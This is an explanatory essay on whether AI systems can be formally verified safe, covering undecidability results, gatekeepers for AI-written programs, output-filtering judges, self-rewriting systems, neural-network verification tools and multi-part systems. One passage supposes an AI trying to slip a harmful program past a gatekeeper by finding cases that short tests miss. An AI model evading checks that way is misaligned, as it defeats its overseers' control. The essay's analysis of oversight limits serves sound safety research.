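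A Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, lets people write verifiable programs as well as unverifiable ones. Two teams, for example, have verified kernels written in C, a general-purpose language. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, but that choice of language would not by itself prevent verification. Their better objection is that a machine that takes the whole world as its input might do harm in ways that no list of forbidden operations covers. That would be a fault in the specification or the environment model, however, and is unrelated to the halting problem.

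### One program at a time

The fact that no procedure decides every program doesn't imply that nobody can prove a particular program safe, though readers of these theorems often infer this. Turing's theorem implies that every procedure fails on some program, but that program may differ from one procedure to another. For any one program, the correct answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", so either a procedure that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is right about it. People still have to find out which one is right, and a proof would establish that.

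For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The program opens the vault if it finds one. Nobody could have certified this program in 1990, when the theorem had no known proof. The halting problem is still undecidable, but Andrew Wiles published a proof of the theorem in 1995, and the computer-checked proof that Anthropic described in 2026 could now serve as a certificate, even for somebody who trusted neither Wiles nor Anthropic.

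Turing's and Rice's theorems give no reason to think that there is no proof of safety for any AGI, but this doesn't mean that there is one.

### A gatekeeper for untrusted programs

Undecidability matters more when somebody else chooses the program. Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper wants a list of permitted programs and a list of forbidden ones and, for each entry, evidence that a computer can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately.

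| Rule | Can evidence expose every program that breaks it? | Can evidence clear every program that obeys it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the vault | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the vault, the gatekeeper can find this out by running it for long enough, and the number of steps it took is the evidence. But if every safe program had evidence of its safety, then by the vault reduction, every computation that never halts would have evidence that it never halts. Someone could then solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for evidence that it never halts, until either the program halted or the search succeeded.

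The other rules fail in both columns because a gatekeeper can't confirm even a violation by waiting. A program that hasn't answered a request might answer it in the next minute, and one that has answered a thousand requests might fail to answer the next one. For the rule about secrets, two reports that have matched so far might differ later, and a report that seems to have ended early might only be slow.

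The word "every" in the table is essential. A gatekeeper who reads the code can clear many safe programs for good. Pérez-Acle's abstract suggests that nothing can, but that is true only of a gatekeeper who watches programs run. He tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Sound checks settled whether the program obeyed the vault rule in 98.2% of cases and made no mistakes.

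### What a time limit costs

Real programs don't run forever, and a time limit makes the question decidable. If every program gets one hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox, with a dummy vault, and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

Suppose a gatekeeper's method never takes more than ten minutes. Somebody can write a program that contains a copy of the method, runs it on the program's own code, and then makes the verdict wrong. The program opens the vault in the eleventh minute if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Such programs were built against eight simple gatekeepers, each at eight different time limits. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven, including one that simulated it for half the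 time, were wrong at every limit.

The same argument applies to real computers, which all have finite memory. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so a program on it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and a method exists for deciding what it will do. But for some programs, any method that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps. With only 300 bits of memory, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

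A gatekeeper can avoid all this by refusing some safe programs. It then needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no program that breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle shows that several working systems do something similar. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs that users want to run inside the Linux kernel, admits only those it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones. Proof-carrying code requires whoever submits a program to supply a proof that it is safe. The Ethereum network instead charges a fee called gas for computation, so every program on it has a time limit. A wrong refusal often matters little, because an AI whose program is refused can submit a plainer one that does the same job.

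He also measured how often ordinary programs cause trouble, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, while 16 steps missed 2.9% and 32 steps missed 0.2%. Across the whole sample, 64 steps missed two unsafe programs and 128 steps missed none.

So random programs rarely hide a violation for long. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the rates would differ for other kinds of program, and nobody writes software by choosing instructions at random. The figures offer some reassurance about accidents, but none about an AI that is trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper, because it would look for the rare programs that a short test misses.

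Longer tests also did not remove one kind of error. Some programs publish the same endless report for both secrets, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stops, one report is longer than the other, so the test wrongly finds a leak. In tests of 64 steps or more, this error affected 0.03% to 0.37% of the programs that obeyed the rule, depending on their length.

### Planning with limited sight

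Undecidability can also arise when the environment model is finite and completely known. In probabilistic planning, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent whose actions change the state of the world with known probabilities. The agent may see only part of the state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no procedure can always decide whether there is a plan that reaches the goal with more than a given probability.

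*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that this is true even in the simplest case, where the agent sees nothing and a plan is just a list of actions. A computer can calculate the chance of success for every list of one action, then every list of two, and so on, and it will eventually find a good enough plan if there is one. If there isn't, the search never ends, because nothing limits how long a successful plan might be. As with the vault, a finite search can confirm that a good enough plan exists, but not that none does.

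Madani, Hanks and Condon's theorem is about finding plans, and checking a given plan is much easier. If an engineer proposes a controller with finite memory, a computer can calculate its chance of success in a finite model by solving linear equations. Limiting the agent's memory can also help with the search. The preprint *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) considers whether agents with a small memory can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. As its title implies, that question is decidable, though all known methods may take exponentially long in the worst case.

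### Choosing a system that can be verified

Engineers can write a program and its proof together and discard any design they can't verify, as the seL4 team did. The undecidability theorems don't rule this out, because engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024 preprint; revised version published in *Scientific Reports*, 2025) applies this reply to AI. The paper accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that a "judge" function approves every output the AI gives. But designers can start with a few components proved correct, combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, and so build an unlimited number of aligned systems.

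Their main example is an ordinary neural network, which does a fixed amount of arithmetic and therefore always halts. If its input has L bits, somebody could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and have the judge check each output. Melo and colleagues concede that this is impossible in practice. A picture of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has 10,000 bits and so about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ possible values.

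Instead they recommend putting the judge inside the system. The network computes an output and the judge checks it. If the output fails, the system gives a fixed output that is certain to pass. The combined system's output therefore always passes, whatever the network has learned. Jilk had proposed a similar device, which he called a deontological governor, and pointed out that developers could verify it once and leave it alone while the agent behind it changed.

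Loops can break the guarantee. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each token, or piece of text, but it might produce tokens forever, so developers limit the number. An agent adds another loop because it uses the model repeatedly, and the judge may have approved each answer without considering the combined effect of the answers. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

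Halting seems less important than Melo and colleagues suggest. The thermostat runs forever and was still easy to verify. A program can also halt a second after doing something terrible, and they say themselves that halting does not make a system aligned. Halting does, however, provide a finished output for the judge to examine.

The filter also needs an output that is acceptable in every situation. A chatbot can usually refuse to answer, but a car at speed may have no acceptable output, since braking hard can also cause a crash. The filter also requires that the judge exist, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty.

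### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint, replies directly to Melo and colleagues. He grants that anyone can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe by searching all its states, although the search may be far too long to carry out. But he thinks that an AGI will rewrite itself, so that a guarantee must cover whatever finite configuration comes next, and he takes this to mean all finite configurations. He then applies a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which is that no procedure can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. (First-order logic is the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", and a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them.)

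This is the same faulty inference as before, with finite structures in place of programs. No procedure can list every such truth, but people can still prove particular ones. For instance, a short induction on the length of the queue proves that in every finite queue somebody is last.

A designer needs a guarantee only for the configurations that their particular system can reach, not for all finite configurations. The designer also has a lot of control over which ones it can reach.

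Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification comes closer to the designer's problem. He treats self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving that status. He concludes that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe unless its behaviour has stopped changing, and he no longer considers such a system general.

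A small example shows that the conclusion is too strong. In this example, a program is safe if it answers every request with a number other than 7, and each rewrite adds 1 to every answer. The rewrite rule turns a program that always answers 6, which is safe, into one that always answers 7, which is unsafe, and it also meets the theorem's other conditions. So no procedure can tell, for every program, if the next rewrite will change whether it is safe. But if the first program always answers 8, later versions answer 9, 10, 11 and so on. Their behaviour never stops changing, yet it takes only one line to prove that no version ever answers 7.

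One technical condition is also odd for a theorem about self-improvement, because it requires the next version's behaviour to depend only on the present version's behaviour and not on its code. An AI that improves itself by studying its own source code would usually violate this condition, since two programs can behave identically and have very different code.

A designer can also choose the rewriting rule. For example, the system might install a new version only if a checker has accepted a proof that the new version meets the requirement and keeps the checker in place. If the first version meets the requirement, so does every later one, by induction. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if the designer restricts the rule enough, but says that the system then loses some of its capacity to improve itself. He is right, because undecidability would lead the checker to reject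 some good improvements for lack of a proof, though it wouldn't lead the checker to accept bad ones.

He also argues that any supervisor able to verify an AGI must itself be an AGI, which would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, also a preprint, had described this regress of verifiers and noted that it typically ends with a human being, whom nobody knows how to verify. The regress is a problem for a supervisor that has to predict what an AGI will do. People have to trust a proof checker too, but the checker doesn't have to predict anything or grow as the AGI becomes more capable.

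Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can break the requirement at every stage and still pass any verifier that approves whatever looks correct. But his verifiers check only how the system behaves on a finite set of inputs. They are testers, so the theorem doesn't cover verifiers that read the code.

Insisting on proofs would still limit how an AI could be improved. Jilk points out that if every successor must carry the same governor, it must also have the same kinds of input and output, with the same meanings, which would rule out many redesigns. Gödel's theorem is also an obstacle for an AI that judges its successors within its own proof system and needs to trust that system. No theorem gives the share of worthwhile improvements that a proof requirement would block, and the share presumably depends on how good the AI is at finding proofs.

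## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

An ordinary trained neural network always halts, so Turing's theorem is no obstacle to proofs about it. Its owner also has a complete description of it, made up of a file of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and a short rule for combining them. But there are usually far too many possible inputs to try them all.

The usual way around this is to exploit the system's structure. A kernel's designers know why their code works and can write that knowledge down as invariants. But nobody chose a network's parameters. A training program adjusted them a little at a time until the outputs were mostly right, without producing an explanation that a proof could use.

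The specification is a problem too, since nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a cat". Researchers therefore mostly verify local robustness, which doesn't need one. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same answer for every input whose numbers each differ from those of x₀ by at most some small amount ε. Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has changed very slightly to make the network give a wrong answer, and local robustness rules them out within ε of x₀.

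For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can stay the same or change by one in either direction, the picture has up to 3³⁰⁷² versions, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. A proof has to cover all of them, even though a person could hardly tell them apart.

Local robustness is a weak property, because proving it for one picture doesn't show that it holds for the next one or that the network's answer is correct. For example, a network that labels every picture "cat" is locally robust on all of them, including the ones it gets wrong.

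### Bounds and splits

A typical unit in a network adds up its inputs with certain weights and then applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and this output:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. A verification tool has to establish this from the parameters. The simplest method is bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. Since x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, each of the two units has an output between 0 and 1, so their total is between 0 and 2.

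This bound is sound but too loose, because the total could reach 2 only if x₁ − x₂ were 1 and −1 at the same time. The ranges over-approximate the possible values, which here causes a false alarm.

The tool can remove the false alarm by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Each case is easy because ReLU is a straight line once the sign of its input is fixed. But a network with n such units may need a split for each one, which can produce 2ⁿ cases.

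Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. A tool can bound each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number. If z is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for the two units gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, so the upper bound is 1, and the tool doesn't need to split.

The bounds that lines give are sometimes too loose. Suppose the second unit is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead. The largest possible output is still 1, but the lines now add up to x₁ + 1/2, which can be as high as 1.5. Tools handle this with branch and bound. They split on the sign of one unit, calculate new bounds for each case, and split again only where the bounds are still too loose. If x₁ is less than x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1, so that case needs no further splitting. If x₁ is at least x₂, the bound is still 1.5, so the tool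 splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives a bound of 1 on both sides. The proof needs three cases instead of four, and in a network with hundreds of units, such savings determine whether the proof finishes.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a counterexample is quick to check, but a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve despite decades of trying.

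The difficulty arises because ReLUs can represent logical statements. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 when "a or b or c" is true, and 1 when all three are 0. A network with many such units can encode a long logical puzzle, and finding an input for which they all output 0 means solving the puzzle. As with undecidability, the result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyze.

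The Reluplex tool extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them as it goes, splitting on a unit only when the unit has needed repair five times. Katz and colleagues tried the tool on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs. The original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which engineers had replaced with 45 networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and scored five possible pieces of advice.

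With 300 ReLUs there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the units to settle the rest. One requirement limited the score for "clear of conflict", the advice to stay on course, when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved that 41 of the 45 networks met this requirement, using about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks of only about 20 units.

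Another requirement was that, under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advice. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. They arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which people decided was acceptable. The specification was therefore wrong, and nobody had noticed until Reluplex searched for violations.

Reluplex did its arithmetic with rounded numbers because exact arithmetic was too slow. Katz and colleagues took precautions against rounding errors but said that the precautions did not guarantee soundness.

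### How large a network can tools verify?

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, held in Lisbon, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for the year before. The best tools in 2025 had converged on one design, which runs on graphics processors and combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A question counts as settled if the tool proves the requirement or finds a counterexample.

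| Networks | Parameters | Requirement | Time limit per question | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in a given range of situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Correct label for a sentence and its rewordings | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
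| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in some or all pixels | 20 minutes at most, on average | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have improved considerably since 2017. Three tools settled all the ACAS Xu questions, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time, in under two minutes per question. Three tools also solved all 100 of the logical puzzles that one team had encoded as networks, some with as many as 100 variables, so these networks were not hard to verify even though the general problem is NP-complete.

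The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers were by far the smallest image classifiers in the table, but α,β-CROWN settled the lowest share of questions about them. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, multiplies computed values together, and this is harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The team that proposed these networks had already cut them down to two or three layers. It had also removed the pictures that were easy to verify or attack, so 125 of 200 is a success rate on hard cases. VGG-16 is much larger, but in some of the questions about it only a single pixel could change.

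Language models are far bigger than any of these. OpenAI reported 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 in 2020, and Moonshot AI reported about a trillion for Kimi K2 in 2025. Many companies no longer publish such figures. Kimi K2 is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer. The number of cases can double with each additional unit, so faster computers alone are unlikely to close the gap.

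The sentence classifiers come closest to language. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns the sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then labels the list. For each sentence, the benchmark has the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated rewordings. The tool had to determine whether every point in the box got the correct label. This requirement held for 433 boxes and failed for 647. Where it held, the proof covered only the small network, not the language model, and a rewording that hadn't been generated could fall outside the box.

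The tools can also make mistakes. One benchmark consisted of 50 questions with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was probably due to a bug. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and another tool reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, although its team had designed the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. They hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

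### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The tools in the competition process the parameters as numbers, without any account of what they do in the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to work out what the parameters do and use this in their proofs. Each of their theorems gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than covering only the inputs close to a particular one.

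The researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers inspected the parameters to find out how the networks did this. A component called the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

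Gross and colleagues turned this description into 102 ways of proving a bound. Each proof is mostly the record of a calculation, so they measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations. These are three of the results, averaged over the networks:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries all 16.8 million inputs) | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
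| The network's division into parts, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism inside each part | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof runs the calculation only for inputs with at most three different numbers and shows that these cover the worst case for the rest. It is about four million times shorter than trying every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The networks are just as accurate as before, so the lost points measure what the proof fails to capture.

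The loss comes from small leftover terms that have no apparent purpose. A proof that doesn't calculate exactly how they combine must assume the worst case. Suppose there are 100 such terms, each between −1 and 1. If they are unrelated, their sum will usually be between −12 and 12, but the proof must allow for a sum as large as 100. In one of the shorter proofs, a cruder treatment of the leftover terms lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% expected from random guessing. These errors also compound from one component to the next, which Gross and colleagues call a key challenge for the method. Some researchers would settle for heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and assume that such errors mostly cancel.

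Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the network's mechanism, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can therefore use the method to grade explanations of a network, and cites further work on it by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). But nobody yet has an explanation of a large language model nearly as complete as the one for these toy networks, which had a single layer and a single attention head.

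### From one output to a whole flight

Nearly all of these theorems are about which output the network gives for each input. But an agent's output affects its next input, and people usually care about the result of the whole sequence.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in certain situations. A network that alternated every second between advising a sharp left turn and a sharp right turn would meet this requirement. Each turn would be sensible if the aircraft kept to it, but the aircraft would instead weave along roughly its old course and hit the other one. To prove that the aircraft never collide, engineers also need a model of how both of them move.

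Verifying the network together with such a model is called closed-loop verification. A tool can calculate the range of possible positions after one step, use that as the starting range for the next step, and continue. But each range is an over-approximation, and the excess width compounds. If every step made the range 10% wider than it should be, it would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps.

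An invariant avoids this, as it did for the thermostat, because the tool only has to analyse one step of the network and its environment. A related method uses a quantity that must fall at every step until the system settles. The 2025 competition included a benchmark of this kind for a simulated four-rotor drone's controller, and α,β-CROWN resolved all 80 questions, but the whole network had only 275 parameters. Another small network, trained to approximate the true equations, represented the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

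An AI agent that books travel online might get its next input from a website or an airline employee. Somebody would have to model both before a tool could look for an invariant, and a proof that the agent's language model is locally robust would not provide a model of either one.

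## Why is the joint behaviour of many interacting parts hard to prove?

Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots, each of which can be in any of 10 states, such as waiting, carrying a box or charging. The robots have 10⁵⁰ joint states, one for each combination of their individual states. A model checker that examined a billion joint states a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to examine them all, and each extra robot would multiply that time by ten. Computer scientists call this problem state explosion.

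*Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla) describes an efficient checking algorithm, whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph of joint states. But that graph is usually enormous, and the first model checkers could handle only a few thousand states. About ten years later, *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long) reported that the limit was far higher.

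Engineers rarely need to distinguish all the joint states. If the robots are identical and it doesn't matter which is which, the model checker only has to record how many robots are in each state. This use of symmetry leaves about 12.6 billion cases instead of 10⁵⁰. Abstraction goes further by merging states whose differences don't affect the requirement. If the requirement is that two robots are never in the charging bay at once, the checker can treat each robot as outside the bay, waiting for it or inside it, which leaves 1,326 cases. The merged model is an over-approximation, because a robot in a merged state can do whatever any of the original states would allow.

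Compositional reasoning avoids joint states by proving something about each part and combining the results. For example, the robots might share one electronic token. Each robot enters the bay only while it holds the token, and passes the token on only after it has left. An engineer can check one robot's program against these rules without looking at the other 49. Only one robot can hold the token at a time, so at most one can be in the bay, and the same argument works for 5,000 robots. This method depends on the designer having chosen rules for single robots that imply the requirement for the whole group, and a crowd that nobody designed may not follow any such rules.

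### Proofs for any number of parts

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no procedure can always decide whether a requirement holds for every number of parts. This remains true even if each part has only finitely many states, as *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) explains. A computer could in principle check any fixed number of such parts, because together they form a finite system, so the difficulty comes from having to cover every number at once.

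Proving that a system behaves correctly with any number of parts can be as hard as deciding whether a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, ever halts. A row of n simple processes can act as a tape with n squares if each process remembers one symbol. A machine that halts uses only a limited stretch of tape, so a long enough row can reproduce its whole run. The claim "no row of any length ever reaches the halting state" is therefore true exactly when the machine never halts. Deciding this is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every machine.

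As with single programs, the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular designs. Engineers often look for a cutoff, a number of parts for which, if the requirement holds, it also holds for every larger number. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) cites such a result for processes in a one-way ring that pass round a single token carrying no data. For a wide range of requirements about k processes at a time, 2k is a cutoff. "No two robots are in the bay" concerns two robots at a time, so if it holds for a ring of four, it holds for all larger rings. The paper also proves that the general problem is undecidable for some other network shapes.

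For any given system and safety property, a cutoff exists. If no number of parts violates the property, 1 is a cutoff, and if some number does, the smallest such number is a cutoff. But engineers need to know the number. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives a small example in which a part can reach a certain state only if there are at least 16 parts. If that state were an error, tests with 15 parts would never find it. For systems whose parts broadcast messages to one another, the cutoff can be too large to be useful in practice. It can grow faster than a tower of powers (2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on) with as many levels as each part has states.

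More parts do not always make a proof harder. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) describes a verification problem that belongs to an easier class when the number of processes is arbitrary than when it is fixed. Roughly speaking, if a spare process is always available for any role, the proof doesn't need an exact count of processes.

### Langton's ant

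Mathematicians can also fail to prove how a system behaves when it has only one moving part and its rules are known. Langton's ant, which Christopher Langton introduced in 1986, moves on an infinite grid of black and white cells. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black cell, then changes the cell's colour and moves forward one cell.

In 1992 Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy published a proof that the ant's path is unbounded, meaning that it eventually leaves any finite region. The proof uses little more than the ant's rules. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. Its position also alternates between two sets of cells, arranged like the light and dark squares of a chessboard, so it always enters the cells in one set horizontally and those in the other vertically.

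Suppose that the ant stayed in a finite region for ever. It would visit some cells infinitely often. Take the rightmost cell in the top row of those cells. After some point the ant never again visits the cell above this one or the cell to its right. If the ant then arrives horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn. But it changes the cell's colour, so on its next visit it turns left and moves up, into a cell it can no longer visit. If the ant arrives vertically, it must come from below and leave to the left, and on its next visit it leaves to the right. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the ant must leave the region.

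*How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) gives upper limits on how long the ant can stay in a region. The same colouring of the region can't occur twice while the ant is inside, so the ant leaves a region of d cells within 2ᵈ steps. For a 9 by 9 square, that is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ steps, but a better argument for squares lowers the limit to 10!, or about 3.6 million.

These proofs do not show where the ant goes after it leaves. From an all-white grid, it draws symmetrical patterns for about 500 steps and then wanders erratically until about step 10,000. After that it repeats a cycle of 104 steps, and each cycle moves it two cells horizontally and two cells vertically. Researchers call this path the highway. *Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) reports that the highway seems to appear in every simulation that starts with a finite pattern, usually after 1,000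 to 100,000 steps for the small patterns it describes.

Each of these simulations can serve as a proof for its own starting pattern, because once the ant has begun its cycle with only blank cells ahead, it must repeat the cycle for ever. But nobody has proved that the ant reaches the highway from every finite pattern. Lutfalla (2025) says in *Sideways on the highways* that much theoretical and experimental work has brought little progress. The proof that the path is unbounded could ignore nearly everything except one corner cell, but a proof about the highway would have to show that the erratic phase always ends.

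Undecidability is a separate matter. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles showed that a starting pattern can encode logic circuits, and that some questions about the ant's path are therefore undecidable. But if the highway conjecture is true, every question about a finite starting pattern is decidable, because you can run the ant until the highway appears and then work out the rest of its path.

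Lutfalla also studied ants on grids with more colours. One six-colour ant enters a diagonal or horizontal highway from some finite patterns, but from another it walks round a rectangle that grows for ever. So simple ants do not always end up on highways, and a proof that Langton's ant always does would have to use something special about its rule.

### What "emergent" means

Researchers call the highway emergent because it appears nowhere in the ant's rules. Luong (2014), in *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems*, found no agreement on what the word means. Some researchers apply it to any unexpected property of a whole that none of its parts has. Others reserve it for harmful surprises, for behaviour nobody could have predicted without running the system, or for properties nobody can derive from the parts.

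Loosemore argues that nobody could guarantee the friendliness of an AGI because it would be a complex adaptive system. The definition of emergence matters for this argument. If emergent properties are by definition impossible to derive, nobody can prove them, but someone still has to show that friendliness would be one of them. If emergent properties are only properties that the parts lack, people regularly prove them. For example, "at most one robot is in the bay" is a property of the group that no single robot has.

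Another example comes from the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their eight neighbours. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Three live cells in a horizontal row form a "blinker". The middle cell survives, the end cells die, and the cells just above and below the middle come alive, so the row becomes vertical. The same rules then make it horizontal again, and the cycle repeats for ever. Boumaza, Tolba and Ober verified the blinker in *Formal Verification of Emergent Properties* by refinement, the method that the seL4 team used for its kernel. For a simulation of flocking birds, they used model checking because refinement was not straightforward.

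*On the Challenge of Developing a Formal Mathematical Theory for Establishing Emergence* (Solow, 2000) gives a more pessimistic example. It describes a simple example of a complex system that appears to have an emergent property, though mathematicians had been unable to prove this for more than 60 years. The Collatz conjecture, from 1937, is a well-known problem of about that age. It concerns what happens when you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Every number anyone has tried eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all numbers do.

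Solow's example is good evidence that a general theory of emergence would be very hard to develop, because the theory would have to settle problems like the Collatz conjecture. The example is weaker evidence about engineering, because engineers don't have to build systems whose safety depends on that conjecture.

Stephen Wolfram has argued that many simple systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the fastest way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Even if this is true of a system's exact state, it need not be true of every property that people care about. Nobody knows a formula for the ant's position at step 9,000 from an all-white grid, but the argument about the corner cell proves, without simulating a single step, that the ant will leave any finite region. To use irreducibility as an objection to proofs about AGI, a critic would have to show that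 safety is more like the ant's exact position than like its escape.

### Spacecraft and ant colonies

NASA faced this problem when it considered sending a swarm of 1,000 small spacecraft to the asteroid belt. Most would carry one instrument each, and others would direct the work or relay messages. The swarm would be out of contact with Earth for long periods, so engineers could not easily correct a mistake after launch. Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues surveyed formal methods for the mission in *Verification of NASA Emergent Systems* and found only two that anyone had used to analyse the emergent behaviour of swarms. They ruled out relying on simulation alone because it can miss harmful behaviours.

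They then used four methods to describe part of the mission. The first was good for finding race conditions, which are errors that occur only when messages arrive in a particular order, but could not be used to evaluate the behaviour of the whole swarm. The second could be used to reason about the probabilities of the craft's actions but not to track the mission's goals. The third could represent goals and changes to them but was poor at prediction, and the fourth was too simple to express goals easily. Rouff and colleagues proposed blending several methods. Their study compared methods for describing a swarm and did not prove a theorem about a swarm's behaviour.

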